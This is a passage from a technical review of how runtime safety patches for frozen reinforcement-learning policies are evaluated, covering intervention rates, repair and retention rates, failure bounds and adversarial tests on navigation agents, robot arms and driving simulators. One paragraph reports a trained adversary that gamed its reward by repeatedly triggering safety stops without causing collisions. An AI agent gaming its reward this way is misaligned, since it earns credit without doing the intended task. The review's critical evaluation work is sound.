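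A patch may also make a policy's behavior worse without lowering its success rate. Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, add a learned correction to a frozen driving policy and switch it on only in states that they judge dangerous but recoverable. Besides safety, they report separate scores for comfort, efficiency and compliance with traffic rules. A car that always reached its destination but braked hard every few seconds would have a perfect success rate and a poor comfort score.

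### How often the patch intervenes

The intervention rate is the share of steps at which the patch changes the task policy's action. It helps explain the other results. If violations fall but the patch overrides 60% of actions, the safe policy is choosing most of the actions. If the patch rarely intervenes and violations stay high, the trigger is missing them.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) proves a bound that makes part of this precise. In the terms used here, for runs of a fixed length,

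violation rate without the patch ≤ violation rate with the patch + share of runs in which the trigger fires.

The patched and unpatched agents behave identically until the trigger first fires, so the patch can change the outcome only in runs where the trigger fires. If the patched agent crashes in 1% of runs and the trigger fires in 5%, the unpatched agent crashes in at most 6%. If violations fall by 20 percentage points in a test where the trigger fired in only 5% of runs, chance or some other change must explain most of the improvement.

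The bound uses the share of runs in which the patch intervenes, which can be much larger than the share of steps. In runs of 100 steps, a patch that intervenes at 0.1% of steps could affect up to 10% of runs. A high share of affected runs doesn't prove the patch prevented anything, since many interventions may be false alarms.

Some patches check more often than the agent acts. The shield in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) repeats its check several times during each robot action. If it checks ten times during each action and overrides the agent only at the last two checks, the intervention rate is 20% when counted by check but 100% when counted by action. Readers can't directly compare rates from papers that use different units.

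### Repair rate and retention rate

A fall in the total number of violations may hide new ones. Guan and Li therefore run the original policy first and sort the test cases by result. They then calculate

repair rate = originally unsafe cases that are now safe / all originally unsafe cases,

retention rate = originally safe cases that are still safe / all originally safe cases.

Most cases are usually safe before a patch, so a retention rate slightly below 100% can cancel the gains from a high repair rate. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 cases are unsafe. A patch with a repair rate of 80% fixes 48 of them. If its retention rate is 95%, it also makes 47 of the 940 safe cases unsafe, so the number of unsafe cases falls only from 60 to 59.

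Guan and Li's own patch did much better, repairing 117 of 244 unsafe scenarios and keeping 1,451 of 1,464 safe ones safe. The other 13 became unsafe, so the number of unsafe scenarios fell from 244 to 140, a net reduction of 43%. Their abstract reports a 48% reduction in safety incidents, but that figure is the repair rate and leaves out the 13 newly unsafe scenarios.

These rates are meaningful only if a case gives the same result when nothing has changed. Suppose an agent crashes at random in 10% of runs, whatever the starting position, and a patch does nothing. If a tester runs each case once before and once after installing the patch, about 90% of the originally unsafe cases will now be safe. The patch will appear to have a repair rate and a retention rate of 90%. Testers can avoid this error by reusing the same random numbers, or by running the unpatched agent a second time as a control.

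### A curve over thresholds

All these numbers depend on the trigger's threshold. Suppose patch A has 2% violations and a 70% success rate, while patch B has 5% violations and a 90% success rate. Neither is clearly better. But if A reaches only 80% success when its threshold is raised until it also has 5% violations, B is the better patch for an operator who can accept that violation rate.

Developers can test each patch at many thresholds and plot success against violations as a curve. The curve runs from the unpatched agent, where the trigger never fires, to the safe policy acting alone, where it always fires. An operator can pick the threshold with the highest success rate within an acceptable level of risk. Developers should choose the threshold on one set of episodes and report results from another. If they try 20 thresholds on the same 100 episodes and report the best, part of the improvement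 will be luck.

### What to compare the patch with

The unpatched agent is the essential baseline, both with and without the attack or fault that the patch is meant to handle. Comparing the patched and unpatched agents under that attack or fault shows how much the patch helps, and comparing them in normal operation shows how much it reduces performance.

Testers should also run the safe policy alone. If it reaches the goal almost as often as the patched agent, the task policy contributes little. If the safe policy never crashes alone but the patched agent does, the trigger may be handing over control too late. Testers can check this by starting the safe policy in the states where the trigger fired.

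Comparing the patched policy with a retrained one shows whether leaving the original weights unchanged was worthwhile. The comparison is fair only if both methods use the same data and a similar amount of simulator time. Guan and Li used the same unsafe scenarios to train their correction and to retrain all of the original policy's weights.

Test cases should be ones that weren't used in training. Guan and Li, for example, examine one dangerous junction in detail and state that they didn't train on it. The same applies to adversaries. Shefin and colleagues took their test adversary from AdvEx-RL, so the test may favour the AdvEx-RL safe policy, which learned from its adversary, over patches developed without one.

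### An adversary that knows of the patch

An attacker who knows how the trigger works will look for dangerous states that it misses. Shefin and colleagues instead directed their attack at states that a risk critic scored as high-risk, and their trigger uses the same critic. Their test therefore could not show what happens when someone attacks in a state that the critic wrongly scores as safe.

Huck and colleagues trained an adversary against the complete system. Their factory robot had a predictive controller and, as a backup, laser scanners that stopped the robot when something came too close. This setup has the same structure as a patch. The adversary controlled a simulated worker's speed and direction, and received a reward for creating dangerous situations. It learned to cause collisions by using a gap between the areas the scanners covered. In 24 of 27 comparisons, it found more collisions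 than a worker moving at random.

That result came from the better of two reward schemes. The other added up the risk at every step, so the worker learned to step in front of the robot, trigger a safety stop, move away until the robot restarted, and repeat. This earned a large reward without causing a collision. Huck and colleagues solved the problem by rewarding only the highest risk reached in each run. A patch may therefore pass an adversarial test because the adversary was badly trained, so testers should first check that the adversary can defeat the unpatched agent.

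A learned adversary may also find the same weakness repeatedly. In Huck and colleagues' tests, it found only slightly more types of collision than random movement did. The adversary's collision count doesn't estimate how often real workers would be hit, because real workers don't try to cause accidents, so testers need ordinary episodes to estimate that rate.

### How many episodes are enough

If the true violation rate is p, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still gives this result a 5% chance satisfies

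(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the violation rate after a test with no failures.

Rahman and colleagues average their main results over 100 test episodes. Even if an agent had no violations in 100 episodes, its true violation rate could be as high as 3%. At that rate, a robot that makes 200 trips a day would crash about six times a day. Lowering this upper bound to 0.1%, or one crash every five days, takes 3,000 episodes without a violation. A single violation in those 3,000 episodes raises the bound to about 0.16%.

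Comparing two agents is harder still. If one crashes in 10 of 100 episodes and the other in 5, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +12 percentage points, so the second agent may be no safer. Running both agents on the same scenarios usually helps, because differences between easy and hard scenarios then affect both equally. Guan and Li use a paired bootstrap to estimate their uncertainty. They draw scenarios at random from their test set, allowing repeats, and keep both policies' results for each scenario together. They repeat this 10,000 times to measure how much the rates vary with the choice of scenarios.

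The 3/n bound applies only to conditions like those in the test, no matter how many episodes developers run. For example, 3,000 trips on a dry floor don't give a bound for a wet one. These trips also test only one trained patch. To judge the training method, developers have to repeat the training several times, because another run could produce a worse critic or safe policy.

### Where the adversary acts

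An attack rate of 50% can mean very different things, depending on which signal the adversary changes.

| Where the adversary acts | Best possible result of a patch |
|---|---|
| On the observation | Safe if the trigger and the safe policy have accurate readings or allow enough margin for error |
| On the action, before the trigger | Safe at any attack rate, if the agent starts in a recoverable state |
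| On the action, after the trigger | No protection at a 100% attack rate, and limited protection below that |

If an attack on the observation reaches only the task policy, for example because the trigger has its own distance sensor, the trigger can reject any resulting bad action. If all parts of the patched agent use the same false reading, the patch can handle only errors within its safety margin, as with the robot whose distance sensor read too high.

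If the adversary changes the action before the trigger checks it, a perfect trigger and safe policy would still prevent every violation, but they could not ensure that the robot completes its task. For example, if the adversary always proposed driving into the wall, the robot would stay safe but reach its goal only by chance.

If the adversary acts after the trigger, it can also replace the safe policy's actions. Suppose it replaces full braking with full acceleration in a quarter of the steps. Average deceleration falls from 1 m/s² to 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 m/s², and the robot needs about 4 m to stop instead of 2 m. At a 50% attack rate, braking and acceleration cancel out on average, and no safe policy can reliably stop the robot. At 100%, the patched and unpatched agents carry out the same actions, so a test can't distinguish a good patch from a useless one.

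Shefin and colleagues report that their attack had little effect on the agent patched with AdvEx-RL, at attack rates up to 100%. This would be hard to explain if the adversary had replaced the final action, so the adversary probably acted before the trigger. The attack rate also covers only the high-risk states that they chose to attack. In other states, the task policy could still move the agent towards the goal, so the agent could succeed even at a rate of 100%.

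## Tests on navigation agents under attack

Shefin and colleagues attacked a trained agent in the places where it seemed most likely to fail, then repeated the attack on three safer agents. The original agent is a point that has to cross a plane to its goal without hitting anything. It learned this task by soft actor-critic and had no safety mechanism. The tests took place in two simulated worlds, Navigation 2 (covered in the main paper) and Maze (covered in an appendix).

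### Choosing where to attack

Shefin and colleagues first recorded 500 ordinary episodes and condensed them into a graph with CAPS, an earlier method from the same laboratory. CAPS groups similar states into clusters, which form the graph's nodes, and gives each cluster a short description in English. Each arrow between nodes represents an action and the probability that it leads from the first node to the second. The researchers then added to each node the estimated future reward and estimated future cost, both averaged over its states.

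A developer can then look for nodes with a high estimated risk, but averaging over a cluster can hide a dangerous state. If nine states have a risk of 0.05 and a tenth has a risk of 0.9, the average is only 0.135. Shefin and colleagues' formal definition avoids this problem because it classes a single state as safety-critical if the task policy's chosen action there has a risk above a limit. In the experiment, however, they describe selecting whole clusters.

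The researchers then ran the agent for another 500 episodes. In the high-risk states, an adversary from AdvEx-RL, already trained to cause crashes, chose some of the actions in the agent's place. The attack rate is the share of states in the high-risk clusters where the adversary acts. If the agent spends 20 of its 100 steps in those clusters, an attack rate of 50% means the adversary chooses about 10 actions.

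### How the three repairs did

At an attack rate of 50%, the unpatched agent's safety score fell by about 72%. If the score was close to 100% before the attack, it ended up at about 28%. An episode can lose at most its entire score in a crash, so at least 72% of the attacked episodes must have ended in one. Shefin and colleagues don't include 50% in their list of attack rates for this experiment (0, 25, 75 and 100%), but the list is probably incomplete, since they also used a 50% attack to test the accuracy of their graphs.

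Two of the repairs kept the original agent and added a safe policy, one from AdvEx-RL and the other from the version of Recovery RL without a planner. The third was an agent trained with SQRL. Shefin and colleagues plot the scores of all three but don't state them in the text. They report that the attack harmed the unpatched agent most, and that the agent with the AdvEx-RL patch was the safest, with little change in its safety or its progress towards the goal under attack.

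The two patches may have had different triggers as well as different safe policies, so the result doesn't show that AdvEx-RL has the better safe policy. Some evidence that the triggers differed comes from a test in which Shefin and colleagues compared the graphs' predictions with what each agent did over about 2,000 steps.

| Agent | Actions predicted correctly | Acting policy predicted correctly | Error in estimated risk |
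|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched, no attack | 63.4% | – | 44.5% |
| Unpatched, under attack | 42.8% | – | 43.1% |
| AdvEx-RL patch | 34.3% | 59.2% | 33.2% |
| Recovery RL patch | 31.7% | 94.7% | 48.4% |
| SQRL-trained | 32.4% | – | 62.8% |

Shefin and colleagues attribute the 94.7% for Recovery RL to low risk estimates, which left most actions to the task policy, so a graph that always named the task policy would also have scored well. The Recovery RL patch may therefore have done worse under attack because its trigger fired too rarely, and its safe policy might have performed well if it had been given control. A fair comparison would use the same critic and threshold for both safe policies and report how often each one intervened.

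The table also contradicts the claim in the paper's introduction that the graphs estimate risk with an error below 33.5% even under attack. Only the graph for the AdvEx-RL patch has an error that low. Shefin and colleagues recommend separate safe policies partly because of this low error, but the graph for Recovery RL, which also has a separate safe policy, has a higher error than the graph for the unpatched agent.

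Some agents may also have faced a heavier attack than others. Shefin and colleagues picked the high-risk clusters from the unpatched agent's graph, so an agent that avoids those clusters receives fewer adversarial actions at the same attack rate. Suppose the unpatched agent spends 20 steps there and a patched one spends 6. At a rate of 50%, the adversary changes about 10 of the first agent's actions and 3 of the second's. Avoiding dangerous states is a real benefit of a patch, but the test doesn't measure how well the safe policy would handle all 10 changes. The SQRL-trained agent has a different task policy, so the states where it is most vulnerable may not be in the chosen clusters.

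### The earlier AdvEx-RL experiments

Rahman and colleagues had already tested AdvEx-RL more broadly, in Maze, Navigation 2 and a third world, Navigation 1. They compared it with seven other methods:

- soft actor-critic without any safety mechanism,
- four methods that build the safety cost into the training of a single policy (a fixed reward penalty, Lagrangian relaxation, risk-sensitive policy optimisation and a critic-based penalty called RCPO),
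- SQRL,
- Recovery RL without a planner.

Rahman and colleagues changed the agents' actions either at random or with an adversary, and raised the rate step by step. Without interference, all seven alternatives were safe. As the rate rose, most of them became much less safe, and the adversary did more damage than random changes. AdvEx-RL was the safest, followed by Recovery RL, especially at high rates. Rahman and colleagues suggest that Recovery RL benefited from its recordings of failures.

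In Navigation 1, Rahman and colleagues also altered the environment, for example its air resistance and noise, with ten times more variation than in training. This made AdvEx-RL less safe too, but it stayed safer than the others. They give its minimum safety score as over 75%, while their abstract calls the same figure an average. Both can be correct, because every score is an average over 100 test episodes and the lowest of these averages may have been just above 75%.

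With 100 episodes, the margin of error on a score of 75% can reach 8 or 9 percentage points, so a small gap between methods is weak evidence that one is better. Rahman and colleagues also don't report in the main text how many times they trained each method.

Unprotected soft actor-critic did reasonably well in these experiments, which is surprising given the 72% drop that Shefin and colleagues later reported. Their attack may have been more damaging because it concentrated on high-risk states, which would support their claim that the graph helps developers find weaknesses. Testing this explanation would require making the same number of adversarial changes in randomly chosen states and checking whether the agent crashed less often, but their main results include no such comparison. The two papers' results could also differ because they used agents of different quality.

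Rahman and colleagues ran an ablation, which measures how much a part contributes by removing or replacing it. They also tested AdvEx-RL in Safety Gym, a standard set of simulated robot tasks with hazards. Both sets of results are in an online appendix, with no summary in the paper, so readers of the main text can't tell how much of the safety came from the trained safe policy and how much from the trigger or the task policy.

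### Where the attack enters

Neither paper's main text states whether the adversary changes the action before or after the trigger checks it, but AdvEx-RL's results at high attack rates suggest that the change came first. Both papers also define the trigger as a test of the task policy's action, and Shefin and colleagues describe its purpose as shielding high-risk states from attacks.

If so, most of the seven alternatives had no chance to respond. Soft actor-critic and the four penalty methods each consist of a single policy, so nothing can reject the adversary's action once it has replaced the policy's own. A cautious policy may recover at the next step that the adversary leaves alone, but at an attack rate of 100% there is no such step. SQRL has a mask, but it filters the policy's proposals before the adversary replaces the action, so it offers no protection against the replacement.

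Recovery RL was the only alternative with a separate safe policy that could take over after the attack, and it came second. A simple explanation for this ranking is that any reasonable check placed after the attack helps a great deal, however the safe policy is trained. The experiments are good evidence for patching in general but much weaker evidence for AdvEx-RL's way of training the safe policy, because only the comparison with Recovery RL is relevant to that method.

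An attack before the trigger is realistic if somebody tampers with the task policy's network or its connection to the monitor. Somebody who takes over the motor commands attacks after the trigger, and these results don't cover that case.

The attacks also did not alter the observations, so the trigger and the safe policy still received accurate readings. The same laboratory addresses false observations separately in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Observation Shielding* (McCalmon, Liu and colleagues, 2023). The paper describes another run-time add-on for existing agents, which predicts what the agent should observe and overrides the reported observation when necessary. It reports that, in tests on simulated walking and hopping machines and a pendulum, the add-on was safer than existing methods under large disturbances. An operator who expects both kinds of attack would need both add-ons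 and would have to test them together.

The navigation tests also leave out the danger posed by other agents. Tongtong Liu, one of AdvEx-RL's developers, points out in the thesis *The Security and Robustness of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (MARL) Algorithms* (2023) that the method considers only an agent's own unsafe behaviour. In Liu's experiments, an attacker who controlled one member of a team cut the team's reward by 33% to 89.6% without tampering with the other members' actions or sensors. Liu proposes extending AdvEx-RL by training agents to assume worst-case behaviour from their teammates, but develops this defence mainly in theory.

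### An adversary shared by attack and defence

The most serious objection to Shefin and colleagues' comparison is that their adversary comes from AdvEx-RL. The AdvEx-RL safe policy learned to behave as differently as possible from this kind of adversary, and it trained from states the adversary had driven the agent into. The test therefore resembles its training, both in the situations it faces and in the actions it has to undo. Recovery RL's safe policy learned from other failures and had no such training.

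The earlier corridor example shows how large this advantage could be. The adversary steers left, so the safe policy learns to steer right. If the same adversary attacks during the test, the safe policy steers the agent away from the left wall each time the trigger fires, and the patch prevents every crash.

Now suppose a second adversary pushes the agent to the right. The trigger fires near the right wall, the safe policy steers right as usual, and the agent crashes. The same patch that worked perfectly against the first adversary is useless against the second. The critic term in AdvEx-RL's training should make a complete failure like this less likely, but a test with only the first adversary could not rule it out.

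Experiments show that this concern is practical. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) tested safe reinforcement learning methods against several attackers that feed the agent false observations. Most of the methods had almost no cost without an attack, but the existing ones were vulnerable to two new attackers. One looks for observations that raise the agent's cost, and the other for observations that raise its reward, which can also lead it into unsafe behaviour. One of the vulnerable methods had already been trained against a different attacker. These agents had no patch, but the results show that robustness against one adversary need not carry over to another.

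Rahman and colleagues' results partly address the objection. AdvEx-RL also did best against random changes of action and in the altered version of Navigation 1. Random changes have no preferred direction that the safe policy could have learned to oppose, but they are a much easier test because many are harmless and successive ones tend to cancel out.

A better test would take little compute in worlds this small. Developers could train several new adversaries, with different algorithms and random starting weights, and attack every patch with all of them. If the AdvEx-RL patch did as well against the new adversaries as against the old one, the objection would be much weaker.

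Even then, the result would cover only simple environments. An agent on a small plane can visit most of the places it can reach within a few hundred episodes, so its critic has relevant data almost everywhere. A robot with momentum, moving parts and a camera has far more possible states. An operator would also have to retune the patch's threshold for each new environment.

### Whether people could tell which agent was safer

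The 270 participants in Shefin and colleagues' user study were students and online workers. A third received only the estimated reward and risk at the agent's riskiest moments, a third received only the graph, and a third received the graph with the estimates added. All participants watched one video in which the agent succeeded without an attack, one in which it failed under attack, and one in which it succeeded under attack with a safety mechanism. They then answered questions about what the agent would do in a risky state, why, and whether it would reach its goal safely.

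| Explanation | Correct answers, unprotected agents | Correct answers, protected agents |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates only | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| Graph only | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| Graph with estimates | 60.4% | 77.4% |

The graph probably helps with unprotected agents, where it raised the score by 12 points. Adding the estimates to the graph made no difference for those agents but raised the score by 3.7 points for protected ones. Each percentage is based on 270 answers, so the 3.7-point gain is a difference of 10 answers and could easily be due to chance. Shefin and colleagues still take it as confirmation that the combination works best.

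The reported score of 40.2% for the Recovery RL patch with only the graph is almost certainly a misprint, because no whole number of correct answers out of 90 gives that percentage. The reported average of 73.7% for the graph also requires a score of 67.8% here, which matches 61 out of 90. With the corrected figure, Recovery RL is only 5.5 points behind SQRL's 73.3%, and that gap is too small to count as evidence against separate safe policies.

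The next table gives the share of participants who correctly picked the protected agent as safer than an unprotected one under the same attack.

| Safety mechanism | Estimates only | Graph only | Graph with estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvEx-RL | 40% | 83% | 70% |
| Recovery RL | 93% | 90% | 90% |
| SQRL | 77% | 80% | 83% |

Of the 30 people who saw estimates for the AdvEx-RL patch, 12 recognised it as safer. Guessing would produce 12 or fewer correct answers about 18% of the time, so this group may have learned nothing from the estimates. For Recovery RL, 28 of 30 people chose correctly with the same type of explanation.

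The difference may come from the risk estimates. Shefin and colleagues say that the estimates for the Recovery RL patch were low. If participants chose the agent with the lower displayed risk, a critic that underestimates danger would make its patch look safer. An operator who judges a patch by its displayed risk could make the same mistake.

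## Tests on robots, vehicles and driving simulators

The navigation agents in those attack tests were points moving on a small two-dimensional plane. Researchers have also patched policies that control robot arms and simulated cars, which have momentum and many more ways to fail. Most of these tests involve no attacker, and the policy fails because somebody has moved an object, another driver does something unexpected, or the original training wasn't good enough.

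### Learning alongside a recovery policy

In 2020, Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks and on a physical surgical robot, the da Vinci Research Kit. They compared it with five earlier methods that handle safety and the task in a single policy. Recovery RL achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per safety violation as the next best method in simulation, and three times as many on the physical robot.

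A method can have a better ratio of successes to violations without causing fewer accidents. A method with 300 successes and 10 violations is three times as efficient as one with 100 successes and 10 violations, but both have damaged the robot the same number of times.

Recovery RL also kept training its task policy during these experiments instead of freezing it. In the block-lifting task, for example, the robot learned to nudge the block clear of its neighbours before grasping it, which a frozen task policy could not have learned to do. The results are good evidence that a recovery policy makes learning safer, but they don't measure how well it would repair a finished policy.

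### Correcting a robot arm's actions

In *MORTAR*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) took two already trained policies for each of five simulated robot-arm tasks: reaching a point, stacking cubes, putting a peg in a hole, balancing a ball on a tray and catching a ball. They left the policies unchanged and used only their inputs and outputs.

Their patch uses a network to predict how well the current run will meet a formal requirement, and it has no safe policy. For the reaching task, the arm's fingertip must come within 0.24 m of the target at some point. A run that gets as close as 0.20 m scores 0.04, and one that gets no closer than 0.30 m scores −0.06. If the predicted score for the proposed action is negative, the patch changes the action in the direction that raises the prediction fastest. It makes up to three changes and stops as soon as the prediction is high enough.

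To train the network, Wang and colleagues recorded 5,000 runs per task and policy. Well-trained policies rarely fail, so they added random noise to the actions, which in one case cut the success rate from 99% to 59%. They then gave every step the final score of its run. This labels many good actions as bad, because a run can go well for 250 steps and fail in the last 50. Even so, the network correctly classified between 83% and 94% of the steps in its test data.

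To avoid jerky movements, the patch multiplies the correction it has found by a step size before applying it, and it doesn't check the result again. If the step size is below 1, the arm's action may still have a negative predicted score.

The table shows success rates averaged over tasks and policies. The strict requirement applies to three of the tasks and tightens the permitted distance, to 0.06 m for reaching. Safe Exploration is an earlier method that corrects actions with a linear model of their effects.

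| Requirement | Unpatched | Safe Exploration | MORTAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (10 combinations) | 96.7% | 89.1% | 97.5% |
| Strict (6 combinations) | 70.5% | 61.7% | 74.2% |

MORTAR's gains are small, and Wang and colleagues give no margins of error for them. The largest gain, 8 percentage points for balancing the ball under the strict requirement, raised that policy's success rate to only 29%. They state that MORTAR had the best success rate on every task under the standard requirement, but in their main results one ball-balancing policy fell from 100% to 93%. A later table gives 100% for the same test.

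Safe Exploration made the robot arms perform worse than they did with no patch. It cut the success rate for catching a ball from 100% to 70% with one policy and from 97% to 60% with the other. Under the strict reaching requirement, one policy's success rate fell from 71% to 21%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a linear model can't describe such complicated movements.

More computation doesn't reliably help either. When the researchers replaced their three quick changes with a general search of up to 100 rounds, one policy's success rate at putting the peg in the hole fell from 82% unpatched to 68%. A longer search can find actions that score well only because the prediction is wrong. The search beat the quick method on some other tasks, but it took 28 milliseconds per decision on average, while MORTAR added 1.3. A controller making 60 decisions a second has less than 17 milliseconds for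 each.

### A physical arm with displaced objects

*TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) reports a much larger improvement, and its test is the one that ran a frozen policy on a physical robot arm. The two tasks were picking a particular candy from a cluttered table and moving an object into a bowl. The policies learned by imitation: for each task, a person guided the arm through the movement 45 times, and a network learned to reproduce it. Such policies tend to fail when objects are not quite where they were in the demonstrations.

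The patch scores each proposed action on three things: whether the camera can see the object, whether the scene resembles the demonstrations, and whether the gripper is in a good position to grasp. A small network sets how much each score counts at the moment. Visibility is important while the arm approaches, for example, but the gripper always hides the object during the grasp. A second network, Q, predicts the lowest combined score in the rest of the run. When Q is negative, the patch adjusts the action until Q is no longer negative, for up to ten steps.

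Q needs examples of failure, and Ahmed and Begum didn't want to produce them on the real arm. They took 100 photographs of the table and built a realistic simulation from them in about 20 minutes. They then ran the policy in the simulation about 500 times per task, with displaced objects and added noise, and about 40% of the runs failed.

In the tests, they moved objects by up to 5 cm, turned them by up to 30° and started the arm in unusual positions.

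| Test | Trials per condition | Success without patch | Success with patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking candy, simulated | 200 | 20.0% | 100% |
| Moving object to bowl, simulated | 200 | 23.3% | 100% |
| Picking candy, physical arm | 50 | 25.0% | 100% |
| Moving object to bowl, physical arm | 50 | 20.0% | 100% |

The patched arm was also faster, taking 74 to 81 steps per trial instead of 92 to 95. It had no failures in 50 trials of each physical task, but its true failure rate on either could still be as high as about 6%.

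Two of the success rates reported for the unpatched policy don't correspond to a whole number of successes: 25% of 50 trials is 12.5, and 23.3% of 200 is 46.6. The success rates also don't fit the number of interventions. In simulated candy picking, the patch intervened 0.63 times per trial on average, so at least 37% of trials had no intervention. Those trials all succeeded, and the unpatched policy would have acted identically in them, so its success rate should be at least 37%, not the reported 20%.

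One explanation is that the unpatched policy started from harder positions. The patch very probably helps, because a policy that fails three times out of four is very unlikely to succeed in all 100 physical trials by luck. But the size of the improvement is less certain than it appears from the table.

Ahmed and Begum also show that this kind of patch needs a signal for how to correct an action, as well as a good trigger. They trained an ordinary classifier to separate safe actions from unsafe ones. It detected danger almost as well as Q, but in 97% of unsafe cases its output barely changed when the action changed slightly, so it didn't show which way to adjust the action. With this classifier, recovery worked only 7% of the time, as judged by a reference version of their own Q. They had trained Q to decrease steadily with distance from successful actions, so that it always gives a direction.

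Another kind of trigger, which treated disagreement between five trained copies of the policy as a warning, did worse. It was hardly better than guessing, because the copies tended to agree on the same wrong action.

### Steering a driving policy back to where it works

Guan and Li apply a similar correction to a car, but their patch is designed to return the car to a situation that the original driving policy can handle, rather than to find the safest action. The original policy then resumes control.

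The safe states fall into two groups. The feasible set contains every state from which the original policy would never crash or leave the road. From any safe state outside this set, the original policy will eventually have an accident. Some of these states are recoverable, meaning that a suitable series of corrections would bring the car back into the feasible set without an accident.

The patched policy carries out

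a_task + g(s) · δ(s),

where δ(s), the residual, is a learned correction, and the gate g(s) is 0 or 1. With the gate closed, the car does exactly what the original policy proposes. With the gate open, the residual shifts the planned path forwards, backwards or sideways at four points over the next two seconds. If the original plan would put the car 7 m ahead after one second and the residual adds 0.8 m, the patched plan puts it 7.8 m ahead.

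Two networks control the gate. F estimates whether the state is in the feasible set, and G estimates whether the car can get back there. In the exact version of the method,

G(s) = β^T,

where T is the number of steps that the fastest safe return takes and β is a discount factor just below 1. G is 0 if no safe return exists. The gate opens when F falls below 0.3 and G is at least 0.1, and closes when F rises above 0.9. The gap between 0.3 and 0.9 prevents rapid switching. With the discount of 0.99 used in training, even a return that takes 200 steps scores 0.13 if it is certain to succeed, so the limit on G mostly excludes states from which recovery is unlikely.

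Guan and Li don't explain how the original policy learned to drive. It may have learned by imitation, since they describe current driving models as trained on large amounts of human driving. They ran this policy in simulation to train F. If a run ended without an accident, they labelled all its states 1. Otherwise, they labelled every state up to the accident 0. They then trained the residual by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for each successful return to the feasible set. They kept the original policy's weights fixed throughout.

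This design depends on the original policy being mostly good. For the robot that always holds its speed, driving towards the wall is outside the feasible set at any distance, and standing still is inside it. The patch would therefore brake at once and return control to the original policy, which would hold the speed at zero, so the robot would never move again.

In a simplified motorway scenario with a slip road and roadworks, Guan and Li found states on the slip road from which the car could have stayed safe but could not get back to the original policy's feasible set. Their patch does nothing in these states, although a separate safe policy that could stop the car and keep it stopped might have prevented an accident.

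### Speeding up at a red light

In one recorded scenario used to demonstrate the patch, the car approaches a red light at 7.7 m/s while another vehicle comes in from the side and stops to let it pass. Under the original policy, the car keeps slowing down for the light. When the other vehicle starts moving again at 11.3 seconds, the car brakes harder, and the two vehicles collide at 14.1 seconds.

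The patched policy speeds up instead. Its gate opens three times, for a total of 2.1 seconds, and the car gets past the other vehicle with 53 cm to spare. Guan and Li repeated the run with each correction removed in turn. The car crashed when they removed either the first or the second, and got past with 45 cm to spare when they removed the third.

The example shows that a few brief corrections can prevent a crash, but the car avoided this one by accelerating towards a red light. Guan and Li don't say whether it stopped there. Their definition of safety covers only collisions and leaving the road, so running a light wouldn't count as unsafe. The other vehicle also followed its recorded path whatever the car did. A real driver might have braked on seeing the car speed up, or swerved into it.

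### The net effect on 1,708 scenarios

The main test used 1,708 scenarios from nuPlan, a collection of recorded city driving with a simulator. Guan and Li compared the patch with a version of the policy in which they had retrained all the weights by reinforcement learning on the same unsafe scenarios. The patch cut the number of unsafe scenarios from 244 to 140, repairing 117 but making 13 safe ones unsafe. The retrained policy repaired 111 but made 593 of the 1,464 safe scenarios unsafe.

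| Policy | Unsafe among the 244 originally unsafe | Unsafe among the 1,464 originally safe | Unsafe in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 244 | 0 | 244 (14.3%) |
| Patched | 127 | 13 | 140 (8.2%) |
| Retrained | 133 | 593 | 726 (42.5%) |

Retraining nearly tripled the number of unsafe scenarios. It also made the car more efficient but less comfortable and worse at following traffic rules. The patch changed the average driving scores by less than half a point out of 100 in the originally safe scenarios, the only ones for which Guan and Li report these scores.

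Patching clearly did better than retraining here, but the retrained policy was a weak baseline. It was trained only on scenarios where the original had failed, so nothing in its training helped it retain normal driving skills. Developers usually limit this kind of forgetting by mixing in ordinary driving or by penalising large departures from the original policy. Guan and Li list such measures in their introduction and argue that they don't prevent forgetting altogether, but the comparison policy doesn't appear to have used any of them.

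The patch failed in more than half of the unsafe scenarios. The gate opened in 202 of them (82.8%), but the car still had an accident in 85 of those. In the 42 scenarios where the gate stayed closed, the patch either missed the danger or judged the car beyond recovery. Most of the failures therefore occurred because the correction either didn't work or came too late.

The gate opened in 85 (5.8%) of the originally safe scenarios. All 13 new accidents must have occurred in these 85, because the patched car drives exactly like the original one while the gate stays closed. About one in seven of these unnecessary interventions therefore led to an accident.

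Harm to safe scenarios matters on ordinary roads, where most drives are safe without the patch. If the patch repairs 48% of unsafe scenarios and makes 0.9% of safe ones unsafe, it prevents more accidents than it causes only when more than about 1.8% of all scenarios are unsafe. The real threshold is probably lower, because Guan and Li chose many hazardous and unusual scenarios for their test, and the gate should open less often in ordinary traffic. An operator would still have to measure this before installing the patch.

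Guan and Li also prove that the patched car stays safe as long as every disturbance leaves it in a feasible or recoverable state. The proof assumes a deterministic environment and exact knowledge of which states are feasible and which are recoverable. The tested car used learned estimates of both sets, so the 48% repair rate is a better guide than the theorem to what the method achieves.

### Penalties at every step or a corrected reward

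Malomgré and Simoens compare checking a safety rule continuously with building it into the reward in advance. Their agents learn partly from a reward model, a network that gives high scores to behaviour resembling a set of demonstrations. A suppression patch lowers the scores around states known to break a rule. The alternative, which they call runtime enforcement, checks the rule at every step and lowers the score whenever the agent breaks it.

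Despite its name, runtime enforcement doesn't override any actions here. Both versions change only the reward, and the researchers train a new policy under each. The experiment therefore compares two ways of retraining, but it still shows the drawbacks a strict rule can have.

In one test, a simulated four-legged robot earned points for moving forward and had to stay within limits on its speed, tilt and hip joint speed.

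| Training reward | Average return | Steps that break a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 2.89 | 88.4% |
| With suppression patches | 5.22 | 80.2% |
| With strict check at every step | 0.20 | 1.9% |
| With graded check at every step | 1.72 | 1.6% |

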